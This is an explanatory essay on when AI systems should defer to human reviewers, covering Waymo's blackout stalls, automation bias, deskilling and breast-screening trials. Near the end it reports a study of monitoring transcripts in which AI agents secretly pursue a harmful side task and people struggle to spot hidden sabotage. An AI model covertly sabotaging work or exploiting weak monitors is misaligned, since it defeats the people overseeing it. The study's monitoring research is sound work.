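| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
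| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation climb well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | The city calls Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire engine, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and the city calls again about the ambulance |
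| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was a second queue, and it filled up for the same reason as the first. The blackout also brought the city about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, so the people who had to move stranded cars were already busier than usual.

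According to Waymo's filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they couldn't proceed without help. Some reports have exaggerated the number of cars involved, including a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, which gives the number of stops as the number of stalled robotaxis. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. These totals don't show which stops did the most harm, and a single car in the wrong place was enough to hold up the ambulance.

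### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. The agents don't watch or drive the cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that an agent answers a request, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool. The car can reject the advice, which may be wrong, and it resolves most requests before anyone answers.

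One agent for 43 cars may be plenty or far too few, depending on how often the cars need help. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, none of the seven companies that the senator questioned would say how often that is. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars and 70 agents, if each car needs 30 seconds of help an hour, 25 agents are busy on average and 45 are free. If 829 cars in one city, just over a quarter of the fleet, start needing that help every six minutes, the total work would take 87 agents, and cars in other cities would have to wait too.

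Better software won't necessarily prevent this. Waymo plans its staffing from past request rates, the time of day and expected mileage, and says staffing will change as the cars need less help per mile. But if the cars request help half as often on normal days and the company halves the number of agents, a blackout that produces the same number of requests will overwhelm the smaller team sooner. The fleet is also growing, from 4,000 cars in October 2026 to a planned 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

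### What Waymo changed and what the city wanted

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and that the requests had worked in smaller outages. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they ask less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, which should let staff act before the queue gets long. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a manager said Waymo hadn't cancelled trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely.

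Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, also looked beyond the driving software, telling Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure". Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that poor handling of a queue can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Some stranded cars were blocking others, so the order in which staff answer them matters. If the car at the front of a line is tenth in the queue for help, the nine cars behind it still can't move after staff have answered them.

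The city's main complaint was that Waymo hadn't prepared for a foreseeable event. SFMTA says that in an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without an effective response. The agency wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with local agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo at first claimed that even the number of stoppages was confidential, then released it three weeks later. At the hearing, the company still wouldn't say how long cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, argued that Waymo needs a workforce that can expand quickly in an emergency.

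The new measures deal mainly with dark traffic lights, but other events can also affect many cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after floods stranded several cars (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The report doesn't mention a shortage of remote staff.

### What to do while waiting

When a self-driving car stops in an intersection to wait for advice, the stop itself may do more harm than any answer it could get. Suppose that crossing without advice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash that costs $500,000, for an expected cost of $5, and that a human agent would always prevent the crash. If blocking the intersection costs $1 a minute, asking is worthwhile only when the answer will come within five minutes. Answers normally come in seconds, but in a blackout the wait can be long enough that asking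 does more harm than good, even though the car's confidence is no lower than on a normal day.

A deferral rule therefore needs an estimate of the wait and a safe default for when the wait is too long. The time a car has already spent waiting shouldn't affect whether it keeps waiting. After ten minutes, it should still wait if the answer is one minute away, but do something else if the answer is six minutes away. Doing nothing is safe when nobody answers Claude Code's prompt about a dangerous deletion, but not for a car in an intersection. It may be better for the car to pull over before asking, or to cross as it would at any four-way stop.

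When many cases share a cause, one human decision can sometimes settle all of them. Waymo can now mark a whole area as having a blackout, so its agents don't have to answer the same question at every intersection. In the moderation example, about 930 of the 1,200 posts would be waiting because of the new slang term. If a senior reviewer decides what the term means and the system applies that decision to all of them, the team can clear the remaining 270 or so in under three hours, rather than spending twelve on the full queue. A mistake in that one decision would affect every post it covers, so it deserves more time and a second opinion.

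## What happens when the human takes the case

The cost rule defers a case when q, the reviewer's chance of being right, exceeds the machine's by enough to justify the review. Designers usually estimate q from decisions that people made before the deferral rule existed, when they saw an ordinary mix of cases and worked without a machine. Once the rule is running, reviewers see mostly cases that are hard for the machine, sometimes with its answer attached and sometimes with only seconds to decide. If these changes make reviewers less accurate, the system will defer cases that the machine should have decided.

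### What the reviewer sees

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether each picture contained an animal. A simple rule deferred to humans the roughly 1% of pictures for which a model's score fell in an uncertain range. In the records used to design the rule, individual volunteers had been right on 96% of pictures. But when 198 online participants judged deferred pictures with no information from the model, they were right on only 58%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

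The drop comes partly from the choice of people and pictures. The participants weren't the original volunteers, and the researchers picked 80 pictures so that the model was right on exactly half. The model was right on 57.7% of all the deferred pictures. Participants who didn't see the model's answer were right on about 66% of the pictures it got right and 51% of those it got wrong, so they would have scored about 60% on the full deferred set. Deferring would have raised accuracy by only about two points on the 1% of pictures that were deferred.

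Each participant saw some pictures with a notice that the model had deferred, some with the model's answer, some with both and some with neither. The right-hand column is derived from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| **No notice of deferral** | 58.4% | About 56% |
| **Notice of deferral** | 61.9% | About 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by about three points, and showing them the model's answer lowered it by more than two. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder, but they didn't record how long anyone spent on a picture. The benefit may also wear off in a real review queue, where every case has been deferred and people would soon stop paying attention to the notice. Only half the pictures in the experiment carried it.

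### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence should count against it. In the Serengeti experiment, seeing the model's answer without a deferral notice raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on the pictures the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. One reason is that about 70% of people already agreed with the model when it was right, but only 45% did when it was wrong, so its wrong answers could sway more people. People were also more easily swayed when they were unsure.

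If those two effects stayed the same size, showing the model's answer would raise accuracy only where the model is right more than 63% of the time. A model can easily exceed that on ordinary cases but may not on deferred ones, which the system defers because the model is unreliable on them. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better with the notice, but the model's answers affected them somewhat differently.

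The usual remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people used a simulated AI's help to choose ingredient swaps that would make meals healthier. Some had to answer first, some had to ask for the AI's suggestion and some had to wait for it. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion with an explanation straight away, though they still followed many. Participants also liked the more effective designs least. The main comparison combined the three designs, so it is better evidence that slowing people down helps than that answering first does.

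*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people who always answered first. The study covered 24 quiz matches in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, stated confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams made 1,440 such decisions.

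| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of its AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer every time | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. These low rates are encouraging, but every team answered first, so the study can't show that answering first caused them. It also had no group that discussed each question again without AI, and a second discussion alone might have corrected some mistakes.

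Answering first also has a drawback, because people look for support for what they have already said. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Decisions based on the AI teammates' stated confidence were right only 52.3% of the time. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when explanations cited specific clues in the question, although this may be partly because the agents explained themselves better on easier questions.

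### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement between a person and a machine is weaker evidence when both rely on the same information. Suppose a tumour is 50% likely before a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray, and 80% likely after. An AI system analyses the same shadow and also gives 80%. The right conclusion is still 80%. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will multiply odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 to 1 and get 16 to 1, or 94%. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*.

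Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when the mistake outweighs the value of the AI's information. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, and the loss is the square of the error. Each source of information has a *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let t<sub>0</sub> be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, t<sub>H</sub> the human's and t<sub>A</sub> the AI's, and let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. The expected losses are:

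- human alone: 1/(t<sub>0</sub> + t<sub>H</sub>)
- AI alone: 1/(t<sub>0</sub> + t<sub>A</sub>)
- human who sees the AI's estimate: 1/T + 2λt<sub>A</sub>/T², where T = t<sub>0</sub> + t<sub>H</sub> + t<sub>A</sub>

In the last formula, 1/T is what the loss would be if the evidence were independent, and the rest is the penalty for overlap. If λ is below one half, seeing the AI's estimate always helps. Above one half, it helps only if t<sub>A</sub> is greater than (2λ − 1)(t<sub>0</sub> + t<sub>H</sub>), so seeing a weak AI's estimate does harm. The table gives the best arrangement for three levels of overlap when t<sub>0</sub> and t<sub>H</sub> are both 1.

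| Overlap (λ) | Human alone is best | Human with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | t<sub>A</sub> below 2.6 | t<sub>A</sub> above 2.6 |
| 67% | t<sub>A</sub> below 0.7 | t<sub>A</sub> from 0.7 to 1.1 | t<sub>A</sub> above 1.1 |
| 85% | t<sub>A</sub> below 1 | Never | t<sub>A</sub> above 1 |

As the AI improves, full automation eventually performs best at every level of overlap, entirely because of the human's mistake in combining the evidence. Someone who combined it correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, since they could always ignore their own information.

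The model is relevant to deferral whenever the reviewer sees the machine's answer. In deferred cases that answer is unreliable, and the reviewer usually looks at the same post or picture, so λ is probably high and t<sub>A</sub> low. Under those conditions, the model supports hiding the answer, as do the Serengeti results. But it is a theory with no data of its own, and it assumes the human has only one flaw. Real people may also give a machine too little weight, which would partly cancel the double counting. Amin and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, training AI systems to predict what people miss or designing displays that separate new information from what the person already has.

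### Only hard cases, or only rare ones

A deferral rule changes how often reviewers see each kind of case, and people adjust to what they usually see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in artificial images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that the problem was hard to remove, because people who expect to find nothing become more willing to answer "no".

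When the machine is good, both human approval of every answer and random audits create this situation, because nearly everything in the queue is correct. Deferral usually has the opposite effect. If 5% of all posts break the rules but 40% of deferred posts do, reviewers may get used to finding violations and start deleting harmless posts. The luggage experiments don't test this directly, but it would be a reason to measure both of the reviewer's error rates on deferred cases instead of assuming they match those in ordinary work.

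The best-supported way to stop people missing rare targets is to show them more targets. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of images with many targets, with immediate feedback, helped people find more targets when they went back to images with few, but also led to more false alarms. Similarly, airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. A moderation team could plant old posts with known answers in the queue. These posts need to be hard to recognise as planted and similar to the posts people currently get wrong.

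When reviewers receive only hard cases, a designer can mix in some ordinary ones. This gives reviewers a sense of what normal looks like, but they spend time on cases the machine could have decided. None of the experiments described here shows how many ordinary cases are enough.

### Paying for vigilance

A reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking. In research summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. A company may then rely on the AI alone, put off adopting it or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

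An example with invented prices shows how this can happen. Suppose checking a case takes effort that a reviewer values at $0.10. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a bonus whenever a case turns out well. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 100%, so a bonus of $1 per case is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time, checking raises the chance from 99% to 100%, so the bonus has to be $10. The employer pays it on every case, including the 99% that would have turned out well anyway.

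If an error costs $400, the less reliable machine costs $40 a case alone and $1 with a vigilant reviewer. The more reliable machine costs $4 a case alone and $10 with a vigilant reviewer. The cheapest option is therefore the less reliable machine with a vigilant reviewer.

Whether pay gets reviewers to check cases depends on what the employer can observe. Suppose 5% of cases are planted errors, and the reviewer earns $2 for each one caught. Checking then earns $0.10 a case on average, enough to cover the effort, and the employer no longer rewards reviewers for being lucky. A $10 bonus for each real error caught would cost the same on average, but a reviewer might check hundreds of cases before earning one. Planted errors make rewards more frequent, but someone has to create them and reviewers have to spend time on them.

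Deferral also helps because it concentrates the machine's errors in the cases it defers. If it is wrong on 30% of those cases, the bonus for good outcomes only has to be $0.33. This fits one of the Wharton summary's recommendations, to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. The summary has no data on the size of the effect in real workplaces, where professional pride and fear of blame also keep people checking.

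People can also stop paying attention when a machine interrupts too often. In a simulation in *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025), users gradually stopped listening to an assistant that gave them advice they didn't need. They made 77% of decisions correctly with no advice, 85% with constant advice, and 91% with advice timed to preserve their attention. The advice was always right, and no real people took part.

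### Sudden takeovers and lost skills

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic argument about skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. People therefore take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation. But skills fade without practice, and an operator who mostly watches a machine gets little. Bainbridge also noted that operators in some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. A sudden takeover leaves no time for this.

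On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators noted that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, and called for more practice in manual flying. The pilots had to take over in conditions they had hardly ever practised in, though the handover alone didn't cause the crash.

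Some evidence also links current AI to skill loss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. It also covered only a few months, so it can't show whether the loss would continue or whether practice would reverse it.

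Bainbridge recommended that operators work by hand for a short time on every shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. Simulators can only teach people to handle emergencies that someone has foreseen. A moderation team could apply the same advice by having each reviewer spend an hour a week judging ordinary posts without machine help. The reasoning is sound, but it is unclear how much practice people need to keep a skill.

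There is better evidence that rotation helps with fading attention. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, but alternating half-hour watches with half-hour breaks largely prevented the decline. This shows that rest helps with a dull watching task, but it doesn't show that rotation preserves expert judgement.

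A safe default for unanswered requests can relieve time pressure. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several self-driving car companies said a car that can't reach its remote staff in time will often pull over. This works only if the car can pull over safely without help.

### A school bus in Austin

Even with time to wait, a deferral can replace a safe action with a dangerous one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes such a case in the preliminary account on its website. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the following sequence for the morning of 12 January 2026:

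1. A school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. The agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

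Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, also passed the bus illegally, so misjudging the situation was not unusual. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't describe what the agent could see.

In his report on remote assistance, Markey cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. He asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. Waymo requires only a local licence from its overseas agents, who make up half of its remote workforce, but this agent was in the United States. A delay also seems an unlikely explanation, because Waymo puts the average delay for its domestic agents at 150 milliseconds and the bus's signals were still on when the car moved off. Neither point rules out a poor image or an unusually long delay.

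The agent's mistake doesn't explain Waymo's wider problem with school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo described a software defect that let cars set off too early after stopping for a school bus. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether the fix worked. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars.

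Under the cost rule, the car was already doing the right thing when it asked. A wrong "yes" would have meant a short wait, while a wrong "no" put children at risk, yet one agent's "no" was enough to set the car moving. A safer design would require more evidence for the riskier answer. For example, the car could stay put until a second agent confirmed that the signals were off, much as the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some identifications. If each agent wrongly answered "no" 2% of the time and their errors were independent, both would do so only 0.04% of the time, but two people looking at the same unclear video would probably both be wrong more often than that.

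### Who should choose the cases

In the designs described so far, the AI decides which cases to hand over. People can instead start with every case and delegate the ones they would rather not decide. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, compared the two approaches. In August 2018, 449 online workers sorted 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each. The AI was a Google image classifier whose confidence matched its accuracy well.

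| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | 71.7% |
| Humans, who may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which may delegate to humans | 87.0% |

The AI delegated a photograph to a human when its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of the humans working alone. Accuracy was close to the 89.9% that a perfect rule would have achieved, and 143 of the 146 pairs of AI and human did at least as well as the AI alone. People who could delegate to the AI did worse than if they had delegated every photograph.

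The 87.0% is an estimate, because the workers in that group sorted all 100 photographs rather than receiving deferred ones, and the researchers calculated afterwards what the team would have scored. They therefore assumed that people would do as well if they saw only the difficult photographs the AI deferred. The changes of a few points that Bondi and colleagues found wouldn't eliminate a ten-point gain, but boredom or a long queue might reduce it further.

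People delegated badly because they couldn't tell which photographs they would get wrong. On easier photographs, they delegated more as the difficulty rose. On photographs that fewer than 70% of people got right, they delegated almost equally often whatever the difficulty. In a second experiment with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues asked for a certainty rating from 1 to 4 on each photograph. Answers with the top rating were right 87% of the time and those with the lowest 43%, so people did have some sense of their own accuracy. But explaining a good delegation strategy to them raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. Automatically delegating every photograph rated below 4 raised it by 2.7 points, which brought people roughly level with the AI alone. They were willing to use the AI, so persuading them to trust it more wouldn't have solved the problem.

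Experience and feedback may help. The quiz study by Gor and colleagues also recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an AI teammate answer on its own. In this part of the game, the first player to respond gives the answer and can lose points for a mistake, so a team could "mute" an AI that guessed too freely. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on, and they got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them. But only 9% of the decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, when the AI may already have lost points. The other 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average.

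These players saw the AI's mistakes as they happened, while the people sorting photographs got no feedback. Their choice was also easier, because muting an AI switches it off for the rest of the game, so they didn't have to decide question by question. The gains depend on estimates of what would have happened otherwise. The two studies suggest letting the machine choose individual cases when its confidence is reliable, and letting people who see the results decide which kinds of case it should handle.

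## What whole systems have achieved when measured

A combined system can be worth having if it makes fewer mistakes than the better of the AI or people alone, or if it makes about as many while using much less of people's time. The strongest medical evidence is for saving time. Tests with language models have mostly measured gains in accuracy, which have been small so far.

### The most that deferral can gain

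Let h be the share of cases that only the human gets right, and m the share that only the machine gets right. No deferral rule can beat the better of the two working alone by more than the smaller of h and m, as the earlier table of 100 cases illustrated. For Sonnet and the human raters in the study by Shi and colleagues, h was 12.7% and m was 15.5%, so deferral could add at most 12.7 percentage points.

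The cap would have been much higher if the humans' and Sonnet's errors had been independent. The humans were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet was wrong on 34.7%, so h would have been 62.5% × 34.7%, or 21.7%, and the possible gain would have been nine points larger.

Real systems can be compared by how much of the maximum possible gain they achieve. In the photograph-sorting experiment by Fügener and colleagues, letting the machine choose which photographs to pass to people gained about 10 of a possible 13 points, which is unusually good.

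### CoDoC

CoDoC, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2023), learns when a diagnostic model for medical images should defer to a clinician. It works with an already trained model and needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis for each past case. From these it estimates whether the model or the clinician was more accurate in each range of scores. Suppose the model was right on 85% of scans scoring between 0.3 and 0.4, and clinicians were right on 93%. CoDoC would then defer new scans in that range to a clinician.

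CoDoC was tested on records from a UK breast-screening programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. It would have found as many cancers as that process did, with 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial models. With the other two, no deferral strategy could have improved much on the existing options.

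These retrospective results come from replaying old decisions, so no clinician worked with CoDoC and no patient's care depended on it. The radiologists made those decisions while reading the full mix of mammograms, and their accuracy might have been different if they had read only the third or so that CoDoC would have deferred to them.

### Breast-screening trials

Prospective trials avoid that problem because radiologists work under the new arrangement. The largest randomised trial with final results is MASAI, in Sweden's national screening programme. It assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for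 screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader, which accounts for nearly all of the reduction in work. Reading every examination twice takes 200 readings per 100 women. Reading 90 once and 10 twice takes 110, or 45% fewer. The measured reduction was 44%.

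The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*. The paper with the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The table combines the trial's three analyses.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
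|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False positives (first 80,033 women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests (first 80,033 women) | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The detection figures come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the interval cancer rates from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the other two rows from *Augmentation or erosion?*. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result showed non-inferiority, meaning that AI support was not worse than double reading by more than a margin set in advance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group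 were advanced or aggressive.

The trial supports giving more human attention to high-risk cases and less to the rest. It doesn't show that a machine can safely decide the rest alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The software also gave advice by marking the images, so the extra cancers detected may be due to those marks rather than to how it allocated the second readings.

The value of the extra detections is also less certain than their number. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up in the following two years. So most of the extra cancers would probably have come to light at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more favourable, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that hadn't spread to the lymph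 nodes.

The risk score is also less likely to flag cancers that radiologists miss. In Norwegian records, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of those it had missed (interval cancers). For a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the missed cancers would have gone to a single reader. Some may have been invisible on the mammogram, in which case a second reader wouldn't have helped.

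The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD came closer to deferral in the strict sense. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the same mammograms, which allowed researchers to compare different combinations of readers. Radiologists discussed any flagged examination before recalling the woman. One radiologist plus the AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists. The AI as the only first reader detected 0.98 times as many (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which was also non-inferior. In that arrangement, the AI would clear most women and radiologists would decide only about the rest.

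Results from routine programmes point the same way, though without random assignment, other changes could explain part of the difference. In Denmark, after AI was introduced, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload fell by a third. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the German PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women. Detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was almost the same.

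England began a much larger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but said in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Hard diagnoses

In breast screening, radiologists and software perform about equally well. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a test in which the gap between physicians and software was large. Microsoft AI's MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The physicians could use reference materials.

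| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Deferral could add little here. The system gets 17 of every 100 hard cases wrong. If the physicians did as well on those 17 as on the other cases, they would get about 6 right, so deferral could raise accuracy by at most about 6 points. On the emergency cases, the limit would be about 9 points. The true limits are probably lower, since cases the system gets wrong are usually harder for people too. A rule would also have to find the few cases physicians would correct without deferring many others. A physician with a 36% chance of being right improves on the system only where the system's own chance is below 36%.

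The gap was widest on the hardest cases, which many designers would send to a person first. It might make more sense for a generalist physician to pass difficult diagnoses to a system like this one than the reverse.

People could still contribute. A simulated case contains only what somebody wrote down, while a physician in a clinic may notice that a patient is confused or is hiding something. Specialists might also do much better than generalists. Even with a correct diagnosis, whether a frail patient should have a risky biopsy depends partly on what the patient wants. The machine's confidence in its diagnosis wouldn't necessarily be low in any of these cases, so a confidence cutoff wouldn't identify them. A case list that reserves certain treatments and tests for human approval would do better.

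### Small gains on questions for language models

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues reported an early positive result for fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They used the AI's confidence to choose between human and AI verdicts on factual claims. Xu and colleagues give accuracies of 80.6% for humans, 87.7% for the AI and 89.3% for the combination. The gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone means about one-eighth fewer errors.

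Xu and colleagues then tried the same approach on a wider range of questions, 1,586 from eight sources, covering science, long documents, web searches, reasoning and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the human answer was the majority view of up to three online raters. They used 40% of the questions to set the confidence cutoffs and the other 952 to test the rules.

The best rules scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of four questions. Three were factual questions that people could look up on the web, and the fourth was in graduate-level science. The gain was less than a twentieth of the 8.9-point cap, and even that is slightly overstated, because 69.3% is the best score among several rules tried on the same test questions.

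The study was too small to detect such a gain reliably. Xu and colleagues had planned for an effect like the one in fact-checking, and they estimated the chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points at 5.4%. That is barely above the 5% chance that a standard statistical test will report a gain when there is none. If a rule changed the final answer on 1% of questions and improved it in seven out of ten of those cases, a study would need about 4,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit or none, but hardly with a large one.

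The model's low confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. On the 122 test questions where the model was least confident relative to others of the same type, it got 37.7% right and the human majority 35.2%, so deferring all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. Choosing between the model's and the people's answers by comparing their confidence on each question raised accuracy to about 42%, but a perfect rule for choosing would have reached 53.3%.

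On the deception questions, raters and the model had to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. Confidence did not predict whether the model was right. All 39 confidence measures the researchers tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, the level of chance. In one set of transcripts, AI agents sometimes carried out a secret harmful task alongside their assigned one. On these, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining highly confident.

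This is frustrating because people could help more on these questions than on most others. They were better than the model at noticing manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, but worse at spotting sabotage hidden in technical work. A human reviewer would be useful if the system could distinguish between these kinds of transcript.

### A larger test with more ways to choose

Shi and colleagues ran a bigger study on 3,957 questions about AI safety, with 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%, and a perfect rule would have scored 78.0%. They built rules for 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration and pairing, using four kinds of signal, with and without calibration, and several pairings of people and models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single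 source.

Part of the explanation is that neither the models' stated confidence nor the human raters' agreement separates right from wrong answers well. AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for the raters' agreement. The comparison is also demanding, because the better single source can be the humans on one dataset and the model on another, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which. Some rules helped on some datasets, but a designer who picked one of these methods would have had no good reason to expect a gain.

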